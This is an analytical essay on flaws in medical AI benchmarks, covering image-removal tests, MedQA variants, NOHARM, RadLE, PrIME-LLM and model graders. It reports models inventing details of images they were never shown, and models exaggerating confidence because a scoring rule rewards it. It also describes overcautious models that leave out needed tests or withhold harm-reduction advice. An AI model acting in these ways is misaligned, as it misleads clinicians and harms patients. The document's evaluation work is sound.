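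The result also means that an accuracy score depends on the distractors as much as on the model. On the same 175 images with the same correct answers, GPT-5 scores 66% with one set of distractors and 91% with another.

In a variant of this test, the team replaced one distractor with the word "unknown". Without the image, "unknown" is the sensible choice, yet GPT-5 picked the originally correct diagnosis 75 times, up from 66. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini also rose, while o3 fell. Guessing could explain part of the increase, because a model that never picks "unknown" is choosing among four options instead of five, which raises its expected score from 35 to 44. Either way, the scoring rule gave the model credit for picking a diagnosis when it could have correctly abstained.

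One question, for example, offers carcinoid syndrome, dermatomyositis, endocarditis, lichen planus and porphyria as options. The answer is dermatomyositis, a disease that inflames skin and muscle. All five models answered correctly with the image. Without it, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini still chose dermatomyositis, o3 switched to endocarditis, and GPT-4o said it couldn't see a picture. When the team shuffled the options, moving dermatomyositis from second place to last, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini still chose it, so they weren't just choosing the same letter each time. When the team replaced carcinoid syndrome with "unknown", Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini stayed with dermatomyositis, but GPT-5 switched to porphyria.

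### Swapping the image and auditing the reasoning

In the fifth test, the team swapped the picture for one showing a disease listed among the wrong options, which made that option the right answer. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 80.8% to 47.5%. GPT-4o's rose from 36.7% to 41.7%.

The team concluded that the stronger models rely on memorised links between pictures and answers. Such memorisation probably explains part of the drop, but the test is weaker evidence for it than the size of the drop suggests. A model that ignored the picture would have kept giving the old answer and scored close to zero, so a score around 50% means the new picture often led the models to switch to the correct answer.

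The new pictures may also have been harder. The team found them through Google Image Search and checked by hand that each matched its disease label. But a picture can match its label without showing enough for a specialist to make the diagnosis. The journal's editors had presumably checked that the original pictures showed enough.

A second published example illustrates this worry. The original image showed a Chiari I malformation, in which part of the brain sits too low in the skull. When the team replaced it with an image of a cerebral aneurysm, all five models answered Paget disease, a bone disorder. If they had been repeating a memorised answer, they would have said Chiari. Their agreement on a new wrong answer suggests that something in the picture looked like Paget disease. In the dermatomyositis question, by contrast, four of the five models still answered dermatomyositis when the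 picture showed porphyria. But both diseases affect the skin, and confusing them in a photograph is an ordinary error.

For the sixth test, the team read the models' written reasoning. Some correct answers came with explanations that described features absent from the image. In other cases the model misread the image at the start and then built a careful argument on the misreading. Some explanations went through orderly steps that had no bearing on the final choice. The preprint gives examples of these patterns but doesn't count them, so it shows that models can reach right answers for wrong reasons, but not how often. Asking a model to explain itself may not reveal its errors, since a fluent explanation can accompany either a right or a wrong answer.

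The team combined the first five tests into a robustness score from 0 to 1. It computed a fragility value for each test, mostly from the change in accuracy. It then subtracted each value from 1 and averaged the results. The formula gives GPT-5 about 0.83 and GPT-4o about 0.95 when applied to the preprint's figures, although GPT-4o is far less accurate.

This average is somewhat suspect, and the separate results are much more informative. The first test penalises a model if its accuracy falls when the image is removed, while the second penalises it if its accuracy stays above chance. GPT-4o's refusals therefore lower its score on the first test and raise it on the second. The fourth test penalises the gain that models made with the image present, even though this is the result most favourable to them. A model that answered at random would score close to a perfect 1, because none of the team's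 changes would affect its accuracy.

The preprint also compares chest X-ray reports written by GPT-5 and GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored higher on all five automatic measures, even though GPT-5 had beaten it by 14 points on the NEJM questions. The measures compare each report with one written by a radiologist, and some reward similar wording, so GPT-4o's lead could partly reflect style. Even so, a hospital that chose a report-writing model by its exam score might have chosen the wrong one.

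Few studies test medical language models by removing parts of the prompt. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a scoping review of 33 studies, found only two (6%) that did so, while about half fed the model misleading information.

### Replacing the right answer with "none of the other answers"

The Microsoft tests on the answer options all kept the correct answer on the list. Suhana Bedi of Stanford and her colleagues removed it in a 2025 *JAMA Network Open* study. According to The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds*, they replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinical expert then checked whether this was now the only correct choice, and 68 questions passed.

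PsyPost's *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions* describes a question from which the correct answer, "Reassurance", was removed. A candidate then has to recognize that the patient needs none of the treatments offered. The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and asked each to reason step by step before answering. All six did worse on the altered questions.

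The size of the drop varied a lot between models. Scimex's *AI may be good at parroting medical answers* reports that DeepSeek's model got 6 of the 68 questions wrong, ChatGPT 18, and Meta's Llama 26. These figures probably count only the answers each model lost because of the change, not all its errors, because as shares of 68 (9%, 26% and 38%) they match the falls in accuracy that the study reports. The exam was small, but the gap between DeepSeek and Llama is too wide to be explained by chance.

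Bedi's team sees the drop as a sign that the models match familiar patterns when they should be reasoning. The drop could also come from the question format. A candidate can choose the best of several options by ranking them, but has to reject every other option outright to choose "none of the other answers", which is harder for people as well. The models may also have learned from thousands of practice questions that this option is rarely correct, a bad habit that would have more to do with exams than with medicine. Giving doctors the same 68 questions in both versions would help to separate these explanations.

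For the 32 discarded questions, the expert could not confirm that every remaining option was wrong, which suggests that many exam questions ask for the best of several defensible choices. A model that picks the second-best option gets no credit on MedQA, even though a patient treated that way might do well.

### Memorised test items

Developers train language models on text from the web, where popular benchmarks are posted, often with their answers. A model may therefore have seen the test questions during training. Researchers call this contamination, and it can produce a high score without medical skill. It is one possible explanation for the Microsoft results. The other is that models pick up clues from how the answer options fit together.

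Altering the questions only partly shows whether a model memorised an answer or inferred it from other cues. A model that had memorised "question 12, option B" would fail once the options were shuffled. If it had memorised "dermatomyositis" instead, it would still answer correctly after shuffling, but would fail when the correct option was removed or the picture changed. The dermatomyositis question looks like the second case. But a model could produce the same results without having memorised the answer, by reasoning that dermatomyositis has a striking rash and that journals often print striking pictures.

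The fall to chance after the team replaced all four distractors also does not show whether the earlier correct answers came from clues in the distractors or from recognising the questions. Many of the questions read only "What is the diagnosis?", so without the picture, only the option list distinguishes one question from another. Replacing the distractors removes both any clues they contained and the means of recognising the question.

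A cleaner test would use questions written after the model's training ended, or questions that have never been published. The possibility that a model has already seen the questions affects even very recent comparisons. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* covers a *Nature Medicine* study in which GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 outperformed two products for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, on several medical benchmarks. One objection in the journal's review file was that MedQA and the study's other public benchmark, HealthBench, could have been in the general models' training data. The same comment included a request for an analysis of such overlap or a fresh set of questions. If the general models had seen the questions before, their lead could shrink or vanish on new ones.

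Another approach is to generate new variants continually. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, published in *Nature Health* in 2026, tests 16 models on unmodified MedQA questions, then alters the questions that each model answers correctly. Its second audit uses HealthBench, a set of open-ended cases that 262 physicians developed.

Altering only the questions a model answered correctly makes sense if the aim is to find out how fragile those answers are, but it means the score can only go down. Suppose a model knows the answers to 80 of 100 questions and guesses the other 20, getting 5 of them right. It enters the second round with 85 correct answers. If that round repeated the same 85 questions unchanged and the model guessed again, it would lose about 4 of the 5 lucky answers. Measuring the effect of the alterations therefore requires comparing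 the results on the altered questions with those on a plain repeat of the originals.

### Whether the results still hold for newer models

Nearly every model in these experiments has a successor, so a developer could fairly object that the errors GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet made in 2025 don't predict how the latest models will do. The differences between models in Bedi's study support this objection. DeepSeek's model lost 6 correct answers when the questions were altered, while Llama lost 26, so a later model might lose none.

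When images are removed, though, the same pattern appears in newer models than those the Microsoft team tested. A Stanford study, reported in The Decoder's *AI models confidently describe images they never saw*, tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro on six image benchmarks, three of them medical, without the images. On average, the models kept 70–80% of the accuracy they had with images, and on medical benchmarks they kept up to 99%.

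Percentages of this kind sound worse than they are because they don't allow for chance. GPT-5's 37.7% without images on the 175 questions is 57% of its 66.3% with them, but random guessing would keep 30%. Counting only accuracy above chance, GPT-5 kept 38%. On yes-or-no questions, guessing gets half right, so a model that scored 70% with images could keep 71% of its score by guessing without them. Chance could explain a figure of 99% only if the model was also guessing when it had the images.

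The Stanford team also tested the models on 200 questions about images in 20 categories, without attaching the images. The models still described visual details in more than 60% of cases, and in 90–100% when the prompt included instructions common in benchmark testing. The researchers then asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from nonexistent X-rays, brain scans, heart tracings, tissue slides and skin photographs, repeating each question 200 times. "Normal" was a frequent answer, but diseases were more common overall, and heart attacks, melanomas and carcinomas were among the most frequent diagnoses.

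The researchers call this a "mirage" rather than a hallucination because the model invents the whole image, not just a detail. In practice it is an extreme hallucination, and it can happen whenever an image fails to upload. An accuracy score can't detect it because a correct answer based on an imaginary X-ray still earns full marks.

SAIL Lab (2026) describes similar tests on three models from mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, in the notes to a leaderboard for medical image models. The lab asked yes-or-no questions about medical images, reworded them to see whether the answers flipped, and ran controls to measure how far each model relied on the image. It used the 500 hardest questions and warns that the resulting rates don't represent the whole benchmark. Comparing them with the Microsoft figures therefore can't show whether models have improved or got worse.

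The lab measures flips by pairs of wordings, so a single different answer can produce a high flip rate. If a model gives the same answer to three of a question's four wordings and a different answer to the fourth, three of the six possible pairs disagree, which is a flip rate of 50%. In the image controls, only GPT-5 mini had a repeat run of the same questions, so there is no measure of how much the newest models' answers vary by chance.

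SAIL Lab is unusually open about its own mistakes. Its earlier scripts marked "yes" as the correct answer to every question, so a model that always answered "yes" would have received a perfect score. For two days in August, its results for GPT-5.6 Sol actually came from GPT-5 mini. Nearly 10% of Kimi K3's answers on one dataset were unreadable because the model's reasoning exceeded the length limit, and the lab excluded those answers. Such errors can easily change a score by more than the gap between two competing models, and readers can't detect them from a published accuracy figure alone.

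The scores go out of date quickly. GPT-5's 37.7%, like every row of the table above, describes one model in 2025. The faults in the exams last longer because they are in the questions and the scoring rule. If the text of a *JAMA* question reveals the answer, next year's model can pick it up too, and a wrong answer key in MedQA stays wrong until somebody corrects it. Clues in the text may even matter more as models improve, since a more capable model should be better at finding them.

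A benchmark can still rule out a model that fails even the easy version of the exam. *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that developers should use benchmarks only to find promising models, never to justify putting one into a clinic, because many systems with strong results on stored data have failed in practice, while some with modest scores have helped patients.

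## Benchmarks that score harm, omissions and misplaced confidence

Exam accuracy counts a harmless error the same as a fatal one, and it rewards guessing. Several newer benchmarks are designed to fix this. In one, specialists rate how badly each piece of advice could hurt the patient. Another deducts points for confident mistakes, and others compare a model's answer with a list of what a good answer should contain.

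### How NOHARM defines harm

The cases in the NOHARM benchmark come from questions that primary-care doctors at Stanford Health Care sent to specialists about real patients. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) selected 100 of 16,399 consultations, ten from each of ten specialties. For each case they listed the things a doctor might plausibly do, such as ordering a urine culture or starting a particular antibiotic, for a total of 4,249 options. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated each option without seeing one another's ratings. The full panel of 29 physicians produced 12,747 ratings.

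The 1-to-9 scale combines whether an option's benefits outweigh its harms for this patient with how severe the harm of a wrong decision would be, using World Health Organization definitions. Harm can come from doing something inappropriate (an error of commission) or leaving out something appropriate (an error of omission). Options in the middle of the scale are considered uncertain, and a model's recommending one does not count as a harmful error.

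In one published example, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a serious reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug. Her next dose was two weeks away and she wanted to continue. GPT-5.5 advised holding the dose, involving her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead at a slower rate, with a steroid and antihistamines beforehand. Wu and colleagues present this as the weaker answer, but it seems careful because it takes account of the patient's wishes, schedules checks every 15 minutes and sets a condition for stopping.

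An error counts as severe only if all three raters called it severe. If two did and the third chose moderate, the error counts as moderate. This makes the severe counts conservative, but they are still expert predictions, since no patient acted on any of the advice.

### What the 22% is a percentage of

The first version of the study tested 31 models and reported severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases. That is the result for the worst model, and a case counts once no matter how many severe errors the model makes in it. Counting the errors themselves gives a different picture. The table shows both, along with an imaginary model that responds to every case with reassurance and nothing else:

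| Per 100 cases | Best model | Worst model | Reassurance only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases with at least one severe error | 9 | 22 | 29 |
| Severe errors in total | 12 | 40 | 29 |

(The best and worst models may differ between the two rows.)

Wu and colleagues write that doing nothing produced more harm than every model they tested. This is true of the number of cases harmed (first row) but not of the number of severe errors (second row). The worst models harmed fewer cases than doing nothing did, but they made nearly two severe errors in each case they harmed, so their total was higher. Whether such a model is better than doing nothing depends on whether two severe errors in one patient are worse than one.

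Neither row estimates how often AI advice endangers patients in general. Three physicians picked the candidate cases for their detail and clinical significance, and each case had been difficult enough for a doctor to ask a specialist, so rates may differ for ordinary questions. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) cites a study of 222 patient questions in which four models gave unsafe responses 5–13% of the time, but "unsafe" in that study may not mean the same as "severe" in NOHARM.

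A 2026 revision of NOHARM adds ten altered variants of each case, for a total of 1,100 tasks, and covers 20 language models and four clinical tools that look up medical references before answering. The share of cases with severe harm now ranges from 2.9% to 24.6%. The measurement must have changed between versions, because the rate for the do-nothing reference rose from about 29% to 37%, and doing nothing can't have become more dangerous. The rise in the top of the range from 22.2% to 24.6% therefore doesn't show that models got worse.

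The revised version also combines harms of different severity into one score by weighting them. A severe harm counts as much as three moderate ones or 24 mild ones. Wu and colleagues chose these weights because the ranking of models stayed stable when they changed the weights slightly. That is a good way to get a stable ranking, but a hospital can't use it to judge whether 24 mild harms are as bad as one severe harm.

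The revised study also has one of the better defences against memorised test items. The researchers published 30% of the cases and kept the rest private. They built two systems that cheated, one by reading the published answers along with each question and the other by training on them. Both did almost perfectly on the public cases and clearly worse on the private ones. None of the evaluated models showed that gap.

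### Omissions and overcautious models

According to the results section, omissions made up 76.6% of severe errors. They were about half of all harmful errors. The abstract of the first version gives the 76.6% figure as their share of errors, without specifying severe ones.

The 76.6% share of omissions among severe errors also partly reflects how the cases are built. When Wu and colleagues simulated a model that picked options at random, 63.9% of its severe errors were omissions. The tested models' share is only about 13 percentage points higher.

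Exam accuracy can't reveal errors of omission, because each exam question requires only one answer. In NOHARM, a model can recommend five sensible actions and still fail the patient by leaving out a sixth. The first version measured this with a "completeness" score, the share of cases in which a model recommended every action whose omission would cause at least moderate harm. Scores ranged from 28% to 67%, so even the highest-scoring model omitted at least one such action in about a third of cases.

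Wu and colleagues found that models with moderate restraint were the safest. They measured restraint as the share of a model's recommendations that were clearly appropriate rather than uncertain, excluding inappropriate ones. Models that recommended too freely did harm, and so did the most restrained models, which can look safe, because they left out necessary tests. When the researchers prompted GPT-5, which was restrained by default, to recommend more freely, its safety score improved. The same change made Gemini 2.5 Flash less safe, because it already recommended freely.

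*IatroBench* (2026) is a benchmark devoted to omissions, which it scores from 0 (no harm) to 4. Its results suggest a model's omissions can depend heavily on the subject. GPT-5.2 scored 0 on several emergency scenarios, but it averaged 3.2 over five runs on one scenario about harm reduction (advice that makes a risky practice less dangerous). Anthropic's Opus scored 0 on the same scenario. A model that withholds advice on sensitive subjects would produce this pattern, and an average over all subjects would hide it.

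NOHARM can only detect omissions of recommendations on its list. Wu and colleagues built the list by prompting eight language models for good and bad recommendations and merging the 17,278 replies. Physicians then checked that each remaining option was plausible. If a patient needed an unusual test that none of the eight models suggested, a response that left it out would lose no points.

Ten internists without AI tools worked through 30 of the cases, and the best model beat them on safety by 9.7 percentage points. The list may favour the models, since a doctor who proposed something useful that wasn't on it would get no credit. The comparison also uses the best of more than 30 systems, chosen after the results were known, which slightly inflates the model's lead. The cases were questions for specialists, so it isn't surprising that generalists missed things. The comparison is decent evidence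 that a good model gives safer advice on written cases than a generalist working alone, but it provides no evidence about specialists.

The first version also compared NOHARM with MedQA, the exam benchmark on which Med-Gemini set its record. MedQA scores had no significant correlation with safety or completeness. Safety did correlate with two general AI benchmarks, at 0.61 and 0.64. Each of these benchmarks accounts for about 40% of the variation in safety between models (the square of the correlation).

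### Points for knowing when not to answer

Plausible but wrong output does more damage when the model sounds confident. Older benchmarks had no way to give credit for expressing uncertainty. *Diagnostic performances of GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, and Gemini 1.5 Pro* tested the models on published radiology quiz cases. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined to answer six of the 324 questions on the grounds that a diagnosis would be irresponsible, and the study marked all six as wrong.

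RadLE (Radiology's Last Exam) is a benchmark from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India. Its first version measured only accuracy, on 50 cases chosen to be hard. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) reported accuracy of 83% for radiologists, 45% for trainees and 30% for GPT-5. Two months later, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reported 51% for Gemini 3.0 Pro through its web interface and an average of 57% over three runs through its API. Those three runs ranged from 26 to 30 points out of 50, a spread of eight percentage points for the same model on the same cases.

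The second version, released in 2026, has 200 cases, asks for a confidence rating from 0 to 4 with each diagnosis, and lets the model answer "I don't know". According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, a high-confidence answer earns full points if correct and loses the same number if wrong, while "I don't know" scores zero.

Suppose a model has probability *p* of being right and stakes *k* points. It gains *k* with probability *p* and loses *k* with probability 1 − *p*, so on average the answer is worth

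*kp* − *k*(1 − *p*) = *k*(2*p* − 1).

The maximum score is 2,000 points for 200 cases, or 10 per case. At full stakes, a diagnosis with an 80% chance of being right averages 6 points, one with a 50% chance averages 0, and one with a 30% chance loses 4 on average.

The radiologists scored 988.7 and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model and was right almost as often as the radiologists, so its lower score must come largely from how it handled the cases it got wrong. The Decoder also reports that several models would have scored much higher if they had passed on more cases. This was especially true of openly available models and models trained for medicine, which answered nearly everything and were often wrong with medium or high confidence.

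The rule is a clear improvement on accuracy, but it has a weakness if gains and losses are equal at every confidence level. The formula is then proportional to *k*, so a bigger stake is better whenever *p* is above 50%. A model that is 55% sure should claim to be certain, and the middle of the confidence scale is never the best choice. Training a model to maximise this score would usefully teach it when to pass, but would also teach it to exaggerate its confidence whenever it answered.

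To reward honest confidence ratings, the penalty for a wrong answer has to rise faster with confidence than the reward for a right one. For example, a low-confidence answer could gain 4 points if right and lose 4 if wrong, while a high-confidence answer could gain 10 or lose 28. A model that was 60% sure would then average a gain of 0.8 points with low confidence and a loss of 5.2 with high confidence. High confidence would score better on average only if the model was more than 80% sure.

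A total score can also hide differences in the behaviour it is meant to measure. A reader who answers all 200 cases with full confidence and gets 149 right and 51 wrong scores 980. A reader who gets 120 right and 22 wrong and passes on 58 also scores 980. The second reader sends more work to colleagues but makes fewer than half as many confident misdiagnoses, and many hospitals would strongly prefer that. RadLE 2.0 partly addresses this by publishing a separate index of how well a model hands uncertain cases to a radiologist, on which Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 came first.

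The 50% break-even point is also a choice. It is based on counting a wrong diagnosis as being as bad as a right one is good, with a referral halfway between. When a specialist is nearby, a model should probably refer a suspected brain bleed unless it is much more than 50% sure of its diagnosis. In a clinic with no radiologist, an answer that is right 45% of the time might be worth having.

RadLE's instructions also explicitly allow models to answer "I don't know". A patient who uploads an X-ray to a chatbot and asks what is wrong doesn't usually offer that option, so a model that sensibly declines to answer in the test may not do so with a patient.

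Developers can train models to state their confidence more accurately, as *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) did for a model that writes radiology reports. In a test of how well the training generalised, the calibration error (the average gap between a model's stated confidence and how well it does) fell from 0.310 to 0.034, and the reports were about as good as before. The trained model seems to use its top confidence rating much less often, giving it to 53 reports, compared with 1,379 for the untrained model. A hospital that skipped review for only those 53 reports would save almost no time.

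### How strictly PrIME-LLM marks a differential diagnosis

The Mass General Brigham study that found 21 models weak at differential diagnosis also introduced a benchmark score called PrIME-LLM. Mass General Brigham reports that the models got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time when they had all the relevant information. In the journal paper, failure rates for differential diagnosis often exceed 80%. The marking scheme casts doubt on the conclusion these figures suggest, that the models can name a disease but can hardly ever think of the alternatives.

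In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested models on 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference. Each case proceeds in stages, from possible diagnoses through tests and final diagnosis to treatment, with select-all-that-apply questions. The models replied in free text. A medical student matched each reply to the options and gave full credit only if it included every correct option and no incorrect one. The paper counts anything less than full credit as a failure.

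Requiring every option to be judged correctly is a harsh standard for a list. If a question has ten options and a model judges each correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others, it will get all ten right with probability 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%, and fail about 80% of such questions. A doctor who listed the four most likely diseases and one that the manual considered unlikely would also fail.

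The paper's accuracy figures support a milder reading. Overall accuracy was between 81% and 90% for every model, and in the paper's statistical model, accuracy on differential diagnosis was about 21 percentage points lower than on final diagnosis. If accuracy on final diagnosis was above 90%, accuracy on differentials must have been around 70% or higher. This is compatible with a failure rate above 80% only if the accuracy figure gives credit for partly correct answers. Models were consistently worse at differentials, but "failed over 80% of the time" mostly means that their lists were imperfect.

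Rao and colleagues conclude that models "collapse prematurely onto single answers". The failure rate alone can't establish this, because lists that are too long also count as failures. The difference is large for patients, because an extra unlikely disease may lead to an unnecessary blood test, while a missing one may be the disease the patient has. A score that separated omissions from additions, as NOHARM does, would be much more useful.

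The researchers also left optional reasoning settings off, so the scores probably understate what the newer models can do. They didn't test clinicians either, and the paper says the study wasn't designed to compare models with them. Nobody knows how many doctors would get full credit on the same questions.

The PrIME-LLM score adds less than it seems to. Rao and colleagues plot a model's accuracy in five domains as the corners of a pentagon, then divide the pentagon's area by the area for perfect accuracy. They say the score rewards balance and separates models more widely than accuracy does. Scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.78, compared with 0.81 to 0.90 for accuracy.

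With five axes at equal angles, the area ratio is the average of the products of neighbouring scores:

(*a*₁*a*₂ + *a*₂*a*₃ + *a*₃*a*₄ + *a*₄*a*₅ + *a*₅*a*₁) / 5.

If all five scores are equal, this is the square of the accuracy. Squaring numbers near 0.85 spreads them out, so most of the extra separation comes from the squaring. The two measures rank the models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.98. The score also depends on the order of the axes. A model with three perfect scores and two of 50% gets 0.65 if the two weak areas are next to each other and 0.60 if they aren't.

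### Models as graders

Free-text advice has to be read to be graded, and physicians are expensive, so most large benchmarks now use a language model as the grader. The best-known example is OpenAI's HealthBench. Physicians wrote its rubrics, but language models generated many of its test conversations.

*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes rubrics in which each criterion names one thing an answer should or shouldn't do and carries positive or negative points. The grader decides only whether the answer meets each criterion. For a question about chest pain, an answer might earn 10 points for telling the patient to call an ambulance and lose 8 for suggesting they wait until morning.

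*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of the AI-written summaries in Google's search results, rechecked the HealthBench grader against physicians. The researchers drew 3,000 answers, with 6,200 physician grades, from HealthBench's validation data and had GPT-4.1 mark them. Agreement, measured by macro-F1, was 0.707, almost the same as the 0.709 that OpenAI's team had reported. Macro-F1 is the average of two scores, one for how well the grader reproduces the physicians' "met" verdicts and one for how well it reproduces their "not met" verdicts. A perfect match would be 1. If half the criteria were met and the grader erred equally in both directions, 0.71 would mean that it disagreed with the physicians about three times in ten.

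Some of that disagreement is unavoidable, because when two physicians gave opposite verdicts on the same answer, the grader had to contradict one of them. For *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark that uses the same measure, two separate groups of physicians graded the same answers, so that the grader's agreement with physicians could be compared with the physicians' agreement with each other. The grader scored between 0.81 and 0.84 against physicians. The cases and criteria differ from HealthBench's, so these scores don't show that it is the better grader.

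An error rate of this size matters less for ranking models than for judging whether a single answer is dangerous. Over thousands of conversations, the grader's random mistakes mostly cancel out, so the average can still rank models properly. But averaging doesn't remove systematic mistakes, so a grader that favours long or confident answers will favour the models that write them.

HealthBench's validation also covers only 34 "consensus" criteria, which apply to many conversations. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, 35,028 of the 41,180 criteria, or 85%, were specific to one conversation. Specific criteria might be easier to grade, since "mentions calling an ambulance" is clearer than a general standard of good communication, but the 0.71 doesn't directly measure how well the grader grades them.

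NOHARM's revised version also uses a model as a grader, with better agreement. Cohen's kappa was 0.804 between the grader and physicians, compared with 0.784 between physicians. The grader's task is also narrower, because specialists have already decided which actions are harmful and it only has to recognise whether an answer recommends them. *No-Harm-Jury* has a panel of language models judge the harm itself in place of physicians. This costs far less, but the models may have learned the same mistakes from the same kind of text, so they could all agree, for example, that an outdated drug dose is safe.

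Even a perfect grader can only mark what the rubric covers. Suppose an answer to the chest pain question tells the patient to call an ambulance, but then recommends 3,000 mg of aspirin instead of 300 mg. If no criterion mentions the aspirin dose, the answer still gets full marks. A physician writing a rubric can list the mistakes people usually make, but a language model can make mistakes nobody would think to list. For example, a rubric for head CT reports is unlikely to have included a criterion against mentioning the "basilar ganglia".

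General criteria such as "contains no inaccurate statements" help somewhat, but they require the grader to have the medical knowledge to spot an error such as a wrong dose, rather than just check listed items. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, about 30% of the criteria described content that an answer should avoid, and the rest described content to include. Such rubrics are well suited to catching omissions that a physician foresaw, but someone who knows the medicine has to read the whole answer to catch a fluent mistake that nobody foresaw.

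## Expert grading and peer review: what reviewers notice

No rubric anticipates every mistake, so developers of systems that generate text still recruit experts to grade samples. How much the experts catch depends heavily on the material they can see and the questions on the grading form. Journal referees review the work later, usually with much less information.

### How a grading study works

Many grading studies show clinicians both the AI's output and a human-written text for the same case. Careful researchers blind the graders by hiding which text came from the AI, so that opinions about AI can't sway the scores. In one emergency-room study described by JMIR, a publisher of digital-health journals, two doctors judged 76 cases without knowing whether the model or an attending physician had written each assessment.

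Most published studies are less careful, or at least report less about their methods. Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues (2024), in *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare*, reviewed 142 studies in which people graded medical language models. Only 29% reported blinding, 14% reported that graders knew the source, and 56% gave no information about blinding. Most studies graded 100 outputs or fewer. For tools that support clinical decisions, where mistakes can be especially dangerous, the median study had two graders and 22 outputs. Tam and colleagues suggest that qualified graders are scarce and expensive. Few studies published their grading instructions, so two people who both marked an answer "accurate" may have meant different things.

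Showing two reports side by side makes some errors much easier to see. If the radiologist's report mentions a nodule and the AI's report doesn't, the grader notices the gap without having to find the nodule. The comparison doesn't help with a nodule that both reports miss. Graders also score the AI's report relative to the radiologist's, so a careless report from the radiologist makes the AI look better.

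### Measuring agreement between graders

Two graders will agree on some outputs by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the share of outputs on which they agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Suppose two graders each accept 90 of 100 reports. They would agree by chance on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 84%, kappa is 0.02 / 0.18, or 0.11, which looks poor. Two graders who each accept half the reports and also agree on 84% get a kappa of 0.68. A low kappa can therefore mean the graders are careless, or merely that nearly every output got the same grade.

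When grades have a natural order, researchers often use a quadratic kappa, which weights each disagreement by the square of its size. A two-step disagreement counts four times as much as a one-step disagreement.

Few studies report how well their graders agreed. Tam and colleagues reviewed 142 studies and found Cohen's kappa in five and a related measure, the intraclass correlation, in three. A common alternative is to average the scores. In *Large language models show high clinical safety but differences in completeness*, ten rheumatologists graded advice about pregnancy and contraception for women with rheumatic disease. Their agreement was low, and the researchers relied on mean scores to reduce the effect of individual bias. The low agreement may be harmless if most scores were near the top of the scale. But an average can also hide an error that only one grader noticed. If nine experts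 give an answer 5 out of 5 and the tenth gives it 1 because the drug is unsafe in pregnancy, the mean is still 4.6. This is a realistic worry, since in the MAIRA-X study only one of three reviewers noticed most of the errors.

### Med-Gemini's chest X-ray panel

Google's evaluation of chest X-ray reports, in *Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini* (2024), was much more thorough than its head CT grading, which relied on one radiologist. The seven readers were five board-certified radiologists and a thoracic specialist in India, and an academic thoracic radiologist in the US. They compared the AI's report with the original for 606 cases, 306 from MIMIC-CXR (a public collection from a US hospital) and 300 from an Indian hospital group. Google masked the origin of each report, randomised the order and used the same six grades as for head CT.

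After the grading, Google measured each reader's agreement with the two thoracic specialists using the mean quadratic kappa. It removed the grades of two readers who fell below 0.2. In the remaining grades, 72% of the AI reports on the MIMIC cases and 88% on the Indian cases were graded clinically acceptable.

Removing the two readers is defensible, since someone whose grades barely relate to the specialists' may have misunderstood the rubric, and including those grades would add noise. But the published figures cover only the five remaining readers. Assuming all seven graded equally many reports, the 72% would fall to 66% if the two removed readers accepted half of the MIMIC reports, and rise to 77% if they accepted 90%. Without their grades, nobody outside Google can tell which way the exclusion moved the result.

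The exclusion also hides the fact that two of the five radiologists who weren't thoracic specialists disagreed with the specialists almost as much as they would have by chance. Radiologists like them would presumably read and sign many AI drafts in practice, so hospitals need to know about this disagreement.

Google also discarded every X, the grade for cases where neither report would lead to correct care. An X is a failure for the AI, so leaving it out raises the acceptance rate. If a tenth of the grades were X, counting them would lower the rate from 72% to 65%.

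Effects of this size are larger than some of the differences Google reported as progress. On abnormal MIMIC cases, graders judged 43% of Med-Gemini's reports at least as good as the originals, compared with 42% for an earlier model, Flamingo-CXR. The earlier evaluation used a different version of the rubric. I would treat the two models as tied on those cases.

Med-Gemini's reports matched or beat the originals in 57% of normal MIMIC cases and 96% of normal cases from the Indian hospital source, although the model had trained on MIMIC reports and never on the Indian data. The Indian cases may have been simpler, or their original reports may have been less detailed, and a side-by-side comparison can't distinguish these explanations.

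The graders' comments show that they noticed serious problems. When they judged that one report would lead to the wrong care, their reasons included missed nodules, missed collapsed lungs and failure to check the position of tubes. These are all omissions, which graders can spot by comparing one report with another.

### Planted errors in CT reports

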